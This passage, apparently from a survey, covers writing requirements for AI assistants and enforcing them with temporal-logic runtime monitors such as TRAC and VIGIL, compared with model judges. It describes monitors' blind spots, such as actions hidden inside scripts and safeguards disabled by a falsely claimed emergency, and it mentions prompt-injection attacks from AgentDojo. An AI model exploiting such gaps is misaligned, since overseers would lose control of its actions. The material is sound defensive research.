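Solvers can also wrongly flag backup rules as redundant. One dialysis requirement keeps a pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above its lower limit, and another covers the pressure falling below that limit. Hall and Eiers' system flagged the second as redundant because it never applies if the machine meets the first. But machines do fail, so an engineer may well want to keep the second requirement.

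One remedy for conflicts and exceptions is a priority order, in which the higher-ranked rule wins. If emergencies outrank referrals, the children's rule becomes `(dose ∧ child ∧ ¬emergency) → refer`. This has several costs:

- People have to agree on the ranking, and one fixed ranking may not suit every situation. Privacy might reasonably yield to safety during an overdose but not during a routine enquiry.
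- A low-ranked rule has to list the exceptions created by every rule above it that can conflict with it, so adding a rule at the top can mean rewriting many others.
- Each exception adds a proposition that the labeller can get wrong. If it wrongly marks a conversation as an emergency, the safeguard is off, and a user who dislikes the safeguard can simply claim that there is one.

A default rule specifies how a monitor should handle a request when information is missing. Suppose 1,000 users ask about a dose without giving the patient's age, and 50 of them are asking about a child. Treating every patient as a child would lead to 950 unnecessary referrals, while treating every patient as an adult would leave the 50 children without that safeguard.

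Defaults also complicate the logic. In ordinary logic, a new fact never removes an earlier conclusion. With a default, the monitor may treat the patient as a child, flag a reply, and then have to withdraw the verdict when the user mentions being 30. A simple fix is to make the rule depend on the information the assistant had when it replied, as in `(dose ∧ ¬adult_confirmed) → refer`, so that the later message doesn't change the verdict.

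The broadest default applies to everything that no rule mentions. An airline assistant with a dozen tools can probably forbid any action not on an approved list, but a general chatbot that allowed only listed topics would refuse most of what people ask it.

### Sentence templates

Many engineers write requirements in fixed sentence patterns to reduce ambiguity. A well-known set is EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) lists its five patterns, shown here with examples for a medical assistant:

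| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Ubiquitous (always applies) | The assistant shall reply in the user's language. |
| Event-driven | When the user names a drug, the assistant shall look up its leaflet. |
| State-driven | While the patient's age is unknown, the assistant shall not state a dose. |
| Optional feature | Where the clinic offers online booking, the assistant shall link to it. |
| Unwanted behaviour | If the leaflet lookup fails, then the assistant shall say so. |

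The patterns separate the condition from the response, which removes much of the doubt about scope, but they don't make vague words precise. "When a user mentions a high dose, the assistant shall promptly warn them" fits the event-driven pattern even though "high" and "promptly" are both vague.

A team also needs to agree on what the template's conditionals mean. According to Fischbach and colleagues, the creators of EARS read them as "if and only if". Under that reading, the children's rule would forbid the assistant from sending anyone else to a doctor, including an adult with chest pain.

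The evidence for templates is moderately good. *On Systematically Building a Controlled Natural Language for Functional Requirements* (2020) reports that an early case study in aviation found EARS made requirements easier to understand and less ambiguous. *Benchmarking requirement template systems* (Großer, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with five template systems on 1,764 requirements. Every system except SPIDER improved all seven qualities measured, and no system was clearly best. But the paper's experiment with 43 people, mostly students, showed that people need substantial training to use templates.

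Most other template systems have less evidence behind them. Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification*, reviewed 133 studies and found that most approaches had been validated only with worked examples or not at all. They list only 21 of the studies as describing approaches adopted in industry. Some systems offer a practical advantage beyond clearer wording. NASA's FRET, for instance, automatically translates its restricted English into temporal logic.

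Language models could reduce the training people need to rewrite requirements as template sentences. Roßkothen and colleagues used 249 requirements that people had split and rewritten as 410 template sentences. Specialists rated the models' template sentences about as highly as those written by people, especially for short requirements.

Letting a model decide what an unclear requirement means is riskier, because models can evidently converge on a reading that people didn't intend. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the scoring criteria on which five model judges disagreed most. For news summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other (by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. For medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

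*ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that adding brief examples to the criteria raised agreement between human and model judges by 3–4%, while having a model expand the wording lowered it by 15–20%. It makes sense to have the model point out possible readings of a requirement and let the author choose one and add examples.

### Requirements that change once people see outputs

Even a careful requirements writer may not know what to require until they read some outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this *criteria drift*. They watched nine industry practitioners use a tool for writing automatic checks. The standard task was to check a model that extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Participants chose or wrote criteria, graded outputs as good or bad, and saw how well the checks matched their grades.

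Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output in which an extracted name was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names were proper nouns.

Another criterion, "no hashtags", was ambiguous. For #Nike, one participant wanted the model to omit the word entirely, while another wanted it to write "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same check, which looked for the # character and so suited only the second participant.

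Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people who each spent at most 40 minutes with the tool. Szymanski and colleagues later tested the idea with ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers), ten lay users and five language models. Each wrote criteria after reading a prompt, then refined or added criteria after seeing three outputs. All the groups changed their criteria, and some of the changes were clearly useful. For example, one dietitian ruled out two diets after a model had recommended them.

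Other changes seem to reflect what the outputs happened to contain. Before seeing any outputs, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking follow-up questions and none about being understandable. Afterwards, they added or revised an average of 0.6 criteria about follow-up questions and 4.2 about being understandable. Experts, lay users and models all began to include features that the outputs already had in their criteria. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting, but they can't fully tell from their study because no comparison group revised its criteria without seeing outputs.

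An author who reverses a verdict hasn't necessarily learned anything, because some reversals may just be inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the ratings was only moderate (0.59, where 1 means identical ratings), although the average rating did not change significantly and the researchers gave qualities such as originality about the same importance both times. Verdicts on dosing replies could vary in the same way, though a research idea is harder to judge.

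Before anyone writes a formula, the requirement's author should read a varied sample of outputs, mark each one as acceptable or not, and note why. Whenever the wording of the requirement changes, the author should recheck the earlier verdicts. It also helps to set some outputs aside to test whether the new wording works beyond the sample that prompted it. If the company later switches models, the author should repeat the exercise, since the new model may produce kinds of reply that the old one never did.

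## Choosing a formal language and building the monitor

Once the author has settled what a requirement means, an engineer chooses a formal language to write it in. The children's dosing rule needs only "if", "and" and "not", because each reply passes or fails on its own. The shop's rule about payment also depends on what happened earlier. A richer language can express more rules, but its formulas are easier to get wrong, and its monitor has to store more and read a more detailed trace. It usually makes sense to pick the simplest language that can state the rule.

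### What each language can express

| Language | What it covers | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | One reply at a time | A reply with tax advice includes the disclaimer | `tax → disclaimer` |
| Arithmetic constraints | Numbers | A payment plan adds up to the balance and takes at most 12 months | `deposit + n × monthly = balance ∧ n ≤ 12` |
| Linear temporal logic (LTL) | What must happen later | After a report of chest pain, the assistant gives the emergency number, now or later | `□(pain → ◇number)` |
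| Past-time LTL | What must have happened already | The assistant announces a refund only after the refund tool has succeeded | `□(announce → ◆refunded)` |
| Metric first-order temporal logic | Individual objects and clock times | The assistant quotes a share price only if it looked up that share in the past 15 minutes | `□∀s (quote(s) → ◆[0,15] lookup(s))` |

As before, □ means "at every step" and ◇ means "now or later". ◆ means "now or at some earlier step", and ∀s means "for every share s". The brackets give a time limit in minutes.

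An SMT solver is useful for arithmetic rules when the reply leaves out a number. Suppose a customer owes $600 and the assistant offers "$60 now, then $50 a month, finished within a year". The solver looks for a whole number n with 60 + 50n = 600 and n ≤ 12. The plan breaks the rule because n would have to be 10.8. At $45 a month, the solver finds n = 12. If the reply states every number, ordinary arithmetic is enough.

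LTL expresses order with two operators. `○φ` means that φ holds at the next step. `φ U ψ` ("until") means that ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before then. "Eventually φ", written `◇φ`, is short for `true U φ`, and "always φ" is short for `¬◇¬φ`.

Amir Pnueli proposed LTL for reasoning about programs in 1977. Its formulas describe infinite traces, which suit a server that should never stop but not a conversation that ends. A later variant, LTL over finite traces, keeps the same symbols but evaluates them on a trace with a last step, which can change what a formula means. For example, if `ask` stands for "Is there anything else I can help with?", then `□◇ask` on an infinite trace requires the assistant to keep asking forever. On a finite trace, it only requires the last message to contain the question, because `◇` means "now or later" and nothing comes after the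 last step.

Some simple-sounding rules are beyond both versions of LTL. For example, no LTL formula can express "every second reply must ask for feedback" while leaving the others unconstrained, although a regular expression can.

Past-time operators don't let LTL express any new rules, but they can make formulas much shorter and simplify the monitor. *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification* (2024) describes monitoring past-time formulas as updating a summary of the execution. For `□(announce → ◆refunded)`, the summary is a single bit that switches from 0 to 1 when the refund succeeds, so the monitor can discard the rest of the conversation.

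Past-time LTL can also catch the shop's unpaid second kettle. The formula `□(ship → ●(¬ship S paid))` uses ● for "at the previous step" and S for "since". It allows a shipment only if there has been a payment and no other shipment since. But if a customer pays for two orders and the shop then ships both, the formula flags the second shipment because it can't tell the orders apart. Separate propositions for each order would work if the engineer knew in advance how many orders there would be.

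Metric first-order temporal logic solves this with a variable. The formula `□∀o (ship(o) → ◆paid(o))` requires each order o to have been paid for by the time it ships, however many orders there are. "Metric" means formulas can also refer to elapsed time.

Engineers can add arithmetic to a temporal rule without moving to a richer logic. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), an agent needs approval before any refund and can refund at most $42. When the agent proposes a $50 refund, the checker compares 50 with 42 and passes "false" to the temporal formula as an ordinary proposition. It keeps running totals, such as the number of calls so far, in separate counters. The temporal part of the monitor therefore stays small.

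### Rules about data and time on recorded runs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested metric first-order temporal logic on recorded tool calls, using the existing monitor MonPoly. Some of the recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and documents an agent reads.

In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule requiring prior approval for every transfer flagged 79.2% of successful attacks but also 44.0% of harmless runs. A revised rule, `□∀p (transfer(p) → ◆known_payee(p))`, allowed transfers to any payee who had already appeared in the account data. It flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 24.0% of the harmless runs. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across the 700 harmless runs from all the recorded models, the revised rule removed 75 false alarms without adding any.

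The blunt rule did badly mainly because the recordings contain no approvals. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. A rule like "no transfer without earlier approval" therefore flags every transfer, and a list of forbidden words would do the same. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where a simulated customer keeps replying, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes a record, so an approval rule could distinguish between runs.

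Kekatos and colleagues found no timestamps in any of the three attack and safety benchmarks they audited, so they wrote their own logs to test deadlines. One rule allows an agent to export data only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. With consent at hour 0, MonPoly accepted an export at hour 12 and flagged one at hour 48. After new consent at hour 50, it accepted an export at hour 60. These tests confirm that the tool computes deadlines as intended, but they don't measure how often real agents miss them.

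### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

A monitor has to give a verdict before the conversation has finished. Alamdari and colleagues use a scheme that Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart introduced in 2006, in which the verdict is "satisfied", "violated" or "undecided". "Satisfied" and "violated" are final, because the monitor reports them only when no continuation could change the result, and some rules can never receive either.

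| Rule | Can the monitor ever report "violated"? | Can it ever report "satisfied"? |
|---|---|---|
| Never reveal a password | Yes | No |
| Mention the returns policy at some point | No | Yes |
| Do not ship before payment is confirmed | Yes | Yes |
| Every valid invoice is eventually paid | No | No |
| Every valid invoice is paid within 30 days | Yes | No |

A monitor can never decide the invoice rule `□(invoice → ◇paid)`. However long the record of invoices and payments, the rule will hold if the company makes a payment at every later step, and it will fail if another invoice arrives and the company never pays again. The monitor therefore can't report a violation even when an invoice has been unpaid for ten years.

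A property is *monitorable* if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a final verdict. The invoice rule is not monitorable, but adding a deadline makes it so: `□∀i (invoice(i) → ◇[0,30] paid(i))`, with time in days. If invoice 7 arrives on 1 March and is still unpaid when 31 March ends, the rule has been broken and no later payment can change that. The monitor needs a clock signal, because an unpaid invoice produces no event that would prompt a check on 1 April.

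The deadline also makes the rule stricter. A company that always pays on day 31 complies with the original requirement but violates the new one every time. Someone with authority over the policy has to agree to the 30-day limit.

Another remedy is to judge open obligations when the conversation ends. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use packaged tools, and Xiao and colleagues also remind the agent of anything it still has to do before the session closes. This works well for the chest-pain rule, because the emergency number is useless after the user has left, but badly for invoices, which a company may properly pay weeks after the conversation in which they arrived.

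These differences affect what a monitor can enforce. A rule is a *safety property* if every violation happens at a definite point and cannot be repaired afterwards. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce any other kind of rule. Such a monitor cannot enforce the chest-pain rule, because stopping the conversation before the assistant has given the number guarantees that it never will. Enforcing that rule requires a monitor that can prompt the assistant or add the number itself.

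### Requirements that no single conversation can violate

A formula in any of these languages applies to one trace at a time, but some important requirements concern many traces together.

Suppose a bank requires its assistant to treat men and women equally. The assistant advises Anna against applying for a loan and encourages Ben, who has the same income and debts. Either answer might be acceptable alone, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares them. Such requirements are called *hyperproperties* because they constrain sets of traces. Two customers in identical circumstances rarely turn up in real use, so it is easier to test for equal treatment by sending the same question twice with only the name changed.

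An error rate is also a property of a collection of conversations. The requirement "at most 2% of quoted prices are wrong" doesn't forbid any particular wrong price. The bank can estimate the error rate by counting errors across its logs. If the true rate is exactly 2% and errors are independent, a sample of 100 quotes will contain three or more errors about 32% of the time, so three errors in 100 are weak evidence of a violation. Alamdari and colleagues leave quantitative properties such as fairness to future work.

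### Updating a formula one step at a time

*Formula progression* is a way to run an LTL monitor without storing the trace. After each step, the monitor rewrites the formula into one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The verdict is "satisfied" if the new formula is True, "violated" if it is False, and "undecided" otherwise.

The rewriting rules follow from the meaning of each operator. Write `prg(φ)` for the result of progressing φ through the current step:

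| Formula | Formula for the rest of the trace |
|---|---|
| A proposition `p` | True if the labeller marked p as true at this step, otherwise False |
| `¬φ` | `¬prg(φ)` |
| `φ ∧ ψ` | `prg(φ) ∧ prg(ψ)` |
| `○φ` | `φ` |
| `□φ` | `prg(φ) ∧ □φ` |
| `◇φ` | `prg(φ) ∨ ◇φ` |
| `φ U ψ` | `prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))` |

For "do not ship before payment is confirmed", the obvious formula is `¬ship U paid`, but it is slightly wrong. "Until" requires the payment to happen eventually, so a customer who leaves without buying anything would break the rule. The *weak until*, written W, drops that demand and progresses in the same way as U. Let F stand for `¬ship W paid`. On the kettle conversation, the monitor calculates:

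| Step | True propositions | Progression | Remaining formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer orders | none | `False ∨ (True ∧ F)` | `F` | undecided |
| 2. Assistant asks for card details | none | `False ∨ (True ∧ F)` | `F` | undecided |
| 3. Payment is confirmed | `paid` | `True ∨ (True ∧ F)` | `True` | satisfied |
| 4. Assistant ships | `ship` | `True` | `True` | satisfied |

If the assistant had shipped at step 2, the calculation there would have been `False ∨ (False ∧ F)`, which is False.

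For other rules, the remaining formula records the outstanding duties. When an invoice arrives, `□(invoice → ◇paid)` becomes `◇paid ∧ □(invoice → ◇paid)`, which requires that this invoice eventually be paid and that the rule continue to hold. A payment removes the first part. The formula never reduces to True or False, so the invoice problem remains.

TRAC, the system Alamdari and colleagues built, repeats this calculation after each of the model's outputs. Whenever the formula changes, it saves the step, the labels and the new formula, so a person can later trace how a violation happened. TRAC guarantees correct final verdicts only if the labeller makes no mistakes, as the shop's failed card payment illustrated.

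The usual alternative is to compile the formula into a finite automaton, a fixed table of states. The shop's rule needs only three states: waiting for payment, satisfied and violated. Each step is a quick table lookup, but a complicated formula can produce an enormous table. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because a company can add or remove a rule without recompiling anything, and a person or a language model can read the remaining formula. Xiao and colleagues describe their rules as automata but also use progression in practice, and the computation per step doesn't depend on the length of the trace.

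Progression can be slow to detect that a rule can't be satisfied. For example, `□p ∧ ◇¬p` requires p to be always true and also false at some point. No trace can satisfy this, so the correct verdict is "violated" from the start. But as long as p is true, progression returns the same formula and the monitor reports "undecided". Such formulas are rare in real specifications, according to earlier work that Alamdari and colleagues cite. They could still arise when an engineer combines two conflicting rules, which is another reason to run a solver on the rules before deployment.

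A monitor also stops providing new information once it reaches a final verdict. If one wrong label triggers "violated" on the first day, the verdict never changes. A variant of TRAC therefore restarts the rule from its original formula after each final verdict so that it can count repeated violations.

### Checking a finite trace with one solver query

Li and colleagues use an SMT solver instead of progression. Their system, VIGIL, converts the recorded run into a list of facts and each rule into a constraint. The solver then checks whether the facts and the constraint can all be true together. If they can't, the run broke the rule.

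One of their examples comes from an agent that processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. The agent estimates the camera's own motion and stores the estimate as M. A later step uses M to work out which objects in the picture are moving. The rule requires every such estimate to pass a check before another step uses it:

`□∀x (use(x) → ◆validated(x))`

On a finite trace, "at some earlier step" is an "or" over the events that have already happened. The agent used M at event 5, so the constraint for that event becomes "event 1, 2, 3 or 4 validated M". None of them did, so the solver reports a contradiction at event 5. Each call looked normal on its own and the final output passed a format check, so a filter that examined one call at a time would have missed the violation.

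Matching the value matters here because the agent did run a validation step later, but on the finished output instead of M. When Li and colleagues removed the values inside commands and let the rules refer only to the kinds of action, the share of violations VIGIL caught fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

VIGIL treats the list of facts as complete, so anything missing from the trace counts as not having happened. VIGIL needs this assumption to detect a missing check, but its results then depend heavily on what the recorder can observe. In one run, the agent called a script that created an archive and then deleted the original file without the required integrity check. Both actions happened inside the script, so they did not appear in the trace and VIGIL missed the violation.

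The facts fix every value, so the solver has nothing to search for, and a simple loop over the events would give the same verdict. The solver's main benefit is that it handles every rule in the same way and identifies the event that broke the rule. The solver took 0.27 seconds per trace on average. Drafting the rules with a language model took another 4.05 seconds, although a company could reuse the drafts.

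### Model judges on temporal rules

A company could ask a language model to check the conversation for violations instead of writing formulas. Several experiments compare such model judges with monitors on rules about the order of events.

Alamdari and colleagues used the three environments from their labelling tests. In the parcel problem, one truck delivers 20 packages under rules such as "package 3 should be delivered before package 2" and "load package 1 at most once". In the cooking game, the agent may pick up the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. In the science experiments, the agent must measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box. Model agents attempted these tasks, and the auditors then searched the logs for violations, with 40 runs per method.

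TRAC with a language model as labeller scored highest in all three environments. Even small labelling models did better with TRAC than the largest models did as judges. The judges still scored lower when they were given examples of violations or a list of the propositions that were true at every step. The second result suggests that they struggled more with the order of events than with recognising them.

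The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers came from TRAC itself, running with perfect labels. A judge was therefore marked wrong whenever it read the English rule differently from the formula. The restart mechanism probably created some such cases. After a second loading of package 1, the monitor reports a violation and restarts, so it would accept a third loading. Most people would call that another violation, but a judge that flagged it would be marked wrong. The comparison also can't reveal errors in the formulas, which the researchers wrote by hand for two of the environments.

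Their synthetic experiment avoids much of this difficulty. They generated random traces with lines such as "Step 5: Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and asked models whether one event eventually occurred and another followed it. The answer was yes for half of the traces. They varied the gap between the two events from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10, and their accuracy fell almost to chance, while the largest models remained accurate.

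The largest models failed in a similar way on a harder rule with 16 alternative chains of events. Accuracy also dropped when the judges had to check up to 20 rules at once, or when each step mentioned more irrelevant objects. Rewriting the rule in more precise English, or adding the LTL formula, did not reliably improve results.

These models are no longer current, and they had no external tools on the synthetic traces. A current model would probably do better, especially if it could write and run a short program to search the trace. But a model that did so would be building a monitor instead of judging the conversation directly.

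Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because people labelled their runs by hand and the judge was a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Of 152 agent runs, 72 broke a rule:

| | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80 harmless runs) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |

VIGIL achieved an F1 score of 92.6%, and the judge 76.8%. F1 falls with both missed violations and false alarms, and the judge raised slightly fewer false alarms, so its lower score came from missing more violations. But the researchers excluded runs where the rule was ambiguous or the trace lacked the necessary evidence, and a judge might have handled some of those better than a formula.

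The advantage almost disappears when a single action reveals the violation. On 629 runs from AgentDojo, VIGIL caught 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the judge caught 297 with 34. A company whose rules mostly concern individual actions might therefore gain little accuracy from temporal logic, though it would still get the same verdict every time it checked the same run.

A judge that intervenes during a task can also be too strict. Xiao and colleagues tested agents on customer-service procedures in seven domains, including banking and hotels, with 40 tasks in each. With a second model checking every call, the agents correctly stopped on 98% of forbidden tasks but completed only 24% of permitted ones. With temporal rules instead, the figures were 98% and 90%. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software the team adapted for the checker. The benchmark also supplied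 its procedures as structured constraints, so the researchers did not have to interpret a vague policy.

Their results on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records with safety risks, are more mixed. The temporal rules reached an F1 score of 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o, but a more elaborate judge with a memory of earlier cases did better. The rules missed records where the risk lay in the meaning of the text. Monitors seem clearly better when a rule depends on order across many steps, while judges can be better when it depends on interpretation.

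### Predicting a violation before it happens

A standard monitor reports a violation when the harmful step arrives. Alamdari and colleagues also built a predictive version of TRAC, which estimates the risk a few steps in advance. Before each action, it has the model generate several possible continuations and runs the monitor on each. The estimated risk is the share of continuations that violate the rule:

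`risk = (continuations with a violation) / (continuations sampled)`

If two of five samples break the rule within the next three steps, the estimate is 0.4. TRAC intervenes when the estimate reaches a chosen threshold. The researchers tried three ways to intervene: generating five outputs and choosing the one with the fewest predicted violations, adding the remaining formula to the prompt in plain English, and handing the next action to a copy of the model instructed only to follow the rules.

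Agents broke fewer rules overall, and every model the researchers tested improved with at least one method in each environment. Task performance did not fall significantly. The researchers chose models that could do the tasks but still broke rules fairly often, so a stronger agent would leave fewer violations to prevent.

The forecasts don't take account of what a customer might say next or what a tool might return, because the model generates its continuations without any new input. They also take a lot of computation, because five samples of three steps each mean 15 extra outputs before every action. That may be worthwhile before an agent transfers money, but probably not before every sentence of a chat.

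## Translating requirements into formulas

The formulas for the shop and the bank were short enough to write by hand. A company with a hundred rules has to decide who or what will translate them, and it has three main options.

| Route | Who settles the meaning | Main cost | Where it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert writes the formula | The expert, after talking to the requirement's author | Scarce specialist time | A few rules where a mistake would be very costly |
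| The author writes restricted English and a tool converts it | The author | Learning the sentence patterns | Many rules of similar shape, such as deadlines |
| A language model translates free text | The model, until someone checks its formula | Checking every formula | Drafting formulas for a long existing policy |

Expert translation is slow. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) worked on Virginia's driving code in *NEUROSTAR*. Earlier researchers had identified 114 sections of the code that apply to self-driving cars but had written formulas for only six. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) write in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* that the cost leads many organisations to skip formal analysis or limit it to a small subset of requirements.

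### From restricted English to a running monitor

FRET, NASA's tool for restricted English, produces the formula, and another NASA tool, Copilot, generates the monitor. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, in *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors*, connected the two in 2022. Their example is a rule against stalling: if an aircraft's airspeed drops below 100 m/s in flight, the autopilot must bring it back to at least 100 within 10 seconds. In FRET, the author enters this as a sentence with fixed fields:

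| Field | In the example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | `in flight mode` | When the rule applies |
| Condition | `if airspeed < 100` | What triggers it |
| Component | `the aircraft shall` | What must comply |
| Timing | `within 10 seconds` | The deadline |
| Response | `satisfy (airspeed >= 100)` | What must become true |

Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes a newer version with an optional field for probability. The path from this sentence to a monitor has six steps:

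1. FRET draws a diagram of when the rule applies and offers a simulator, so that the author can check the timing.
2. FRET generates a past-time formula. At its core is `◆[10,10] drop → ◆[0,10) fast`: if the speed dropped below 100 exactly 10 seconds ago, it has been back to 100 at some point since. The full formula also handles the start and end of flight mode, and mentions the airspeed 16 times.
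3. The author says where each variable comes from. `airspeed` is a sensor reading, while `flight` is shorthand for `altitude > 0`.
4. A program called Ogma rewrites the formula in Copilot's language.
5. Copilot turns it into C code without loops or dynamic memory, so the monitor runs in predictable time and memory.
6. Engineers connect the code to the aircraft's software, which feeds in sensor readings and calls the monitor at each step. They also write the function that runs when the monitor detects a violation.

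Perez and colleagues tested the resulting monitor in a flight simulator. They stalled the aircraft, and the monitor reported a violation after 10 seconds. It kept reporting a violation after the aircraft recovered, because the formula is true only if the rule has held at every step so far.

Few people could write the full formula by hand without a mistake, so the automatic conversion is valuable. But it starts from a sentence the author has written, and this sentence already differs from the original rule. The rule requires the autopilot to regain speed, while the FRET version only requires the aircraft to regain it, so a pilot who does so manually also satisfies the requirement. The variables can also be defined incorrectly. If the sensor measures altitude from sea level, a plane parked in Denver is treated as flying far below the required speed.

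The shop's rule would also keep its flaw. Someone could write that before payment the assistant shall always satisfy `!ship` (not shipping). *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) explains that a "before" scope ends the first time the named mode holds, so the rule would still let the unpaid second kettle ship.

### Four ways to use a language model

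Most requirements are written in free text, and language models are now the most common way to translate them into formulas, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026).

The simplest method is to show a language model a few examples and ask for a formula. Newcomb and Ochoa did this with 15 requirements from seven software specification documents. Six models made five attempts at each requirement, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. About three quarters were correct. GPT 5.2 did best, at 83%, and GPT 5-mini worst, at 63%. At least one of a model's five attempts was correct for 87% to 93% of requirements, but that only helps if someone can recognise the correct one.

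The hardest requirement for the models looked easy. It permits a manual override except under two special conditions, EMCON and HERO, and only 17% of attempts were correct. GPT 5-mini, for example, produced a formula of this form:

`□((auto ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → ○override_permitted)`

This formula requires the system to permit the override in normal conditions, but it doesn't forbid the override under EMCON, so a system that permits it in both cases would pass. The exception needs the reverse implication: `□(override_permitted → (¬emcon ∧ ¬hero))`. A rule for a shop assistant such as "refunds are allowed except on sale items" can be mistranslated in the same way, and the resulting monitor would never block a refund.

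*Decomposition* means having the model break the requirement into parts before it builds the formula. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) argues for this method because GPT-4o, asked for the formula in one step, got only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements right. It was good at finding the propositions but often combined them wrongly, especially when the timing was implicit. An earlier tool, nl2spec, shows which phrase each part of the formula came from, so the user can correct one part and keep the rest. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its results on 36 difficult requirements. With Codex, an older OpenAI model, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 86.1% with corrections. Much of that gain presumably came from the user, who knew what the requirement meant.

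With an *intermediate language*, the model writes something close to English and a fixed program converts it into a formula. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026), the model might write "always, if q, then eventually s", which the program converts to `□(q → ◇s)`. Quansah and Bonnah trained a small model (3 billion parameters) on requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices. It got 27.8% of formulas right, compared with 16.7% when it wrote the logic directly.

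Quansah and Bonnah also examined 100 wrong formulas that had passed their automatic checks. In 41 of them, the model had grouped the parts wrongly, for instance by writing `(p U q) → r` instead of `p U (q → r)`. The intermediate language may not do much to prevent these errors, because its published rules contain no brackets. Under those rules, "p and q or r" could mean either `(p ∧ q) ∨ r` or `p ∧ (q ∨ r)`. The working software presumably adds brackets, since one of its repair steps fixes unbalanced ones.

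The last method is to generate several candidate formulas and compare their meanings. Saha and colleagues' system, NeuroSTAR, gets four candidates from two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5. It converts each formula into an automaton and computes traces that some candidates accept and others reject. For example, two candidates for the shop's rule are `¬ship W paid` and `□(ship → ●(¬ship S paid))`. Only the first accepts the trace "pay, ship, ship". NeuroSTAR then prompts a model to judge whether the English allows that trace, and returns the answer to the two models so that they can revise their formulas. It repeats this until the candidates agree closely enough.

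The method makes sense because judging one concrete trace is easier than writing a whole formula. But it can't detect a mistake that all the candidates share. If all four are equivalent at the start, NeuroSTAR accepts them without consulting the judge. Saha and colleagues designed it this way because, in their tests, the models were much more likely to all be right than to all be wrong.

### Reported accuracy

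An early study of planning problems, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024), tested how well models translate descriptions of puzzles, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a language that planning programs can read. GPT-4o's output was well formed in 96.1% of cases, and a planner could solve 94.4% of the resulting problems, but only 24.8% matched the description. The best fine-tuned model, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%. A significant share of the errors came from models repeatedly adding object types that these puzzles don't use.

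These results are dated, since the models are more than two years old, and they concern planning puzzles rather than safety rules. They are still influential. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites the range of 24.8% to 34.2% as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for agent safety.

Newer results on temporal logic vary enormously:

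| Study | Date | Best system | Test | Correct in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andresel and colleagues | March 2026 | Qwen2.5-14B with added tools | 70 short requirements | 78.6% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | May 2026 | Their own 3-billion-parameter model | Requirements from 13 fields | 27.8% |
| Bayat and colleagues | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5,900 descriptions of random formulas | 69.0% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | August 2026 | GPT 5.2 | 15 software requirements | 83% |
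| Saha and colleagues | September 2026 | NeuroSTAR | 84 robot instructions | 96.4% |
| Saha and colleagues | September 2026 | NeuroSTAR | 49 synthetic requirements | 100% |

The differences probably reflect the tests more than the methods. Quansah and Bonnah compared their system only with models from 2024, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 15.4%. A current model might well beat both their system and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but none of these studies includes models released in autumn 2026.

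The clearest evidence about what makes translation difficult comes from Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They generated random formulas, described them in English and asked five models to recover them. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English mattered much less. The largest formula had 80 symbols, so the test is harder than translating most real policies. Even so, the result is another reason to split compound requirements before translating them.

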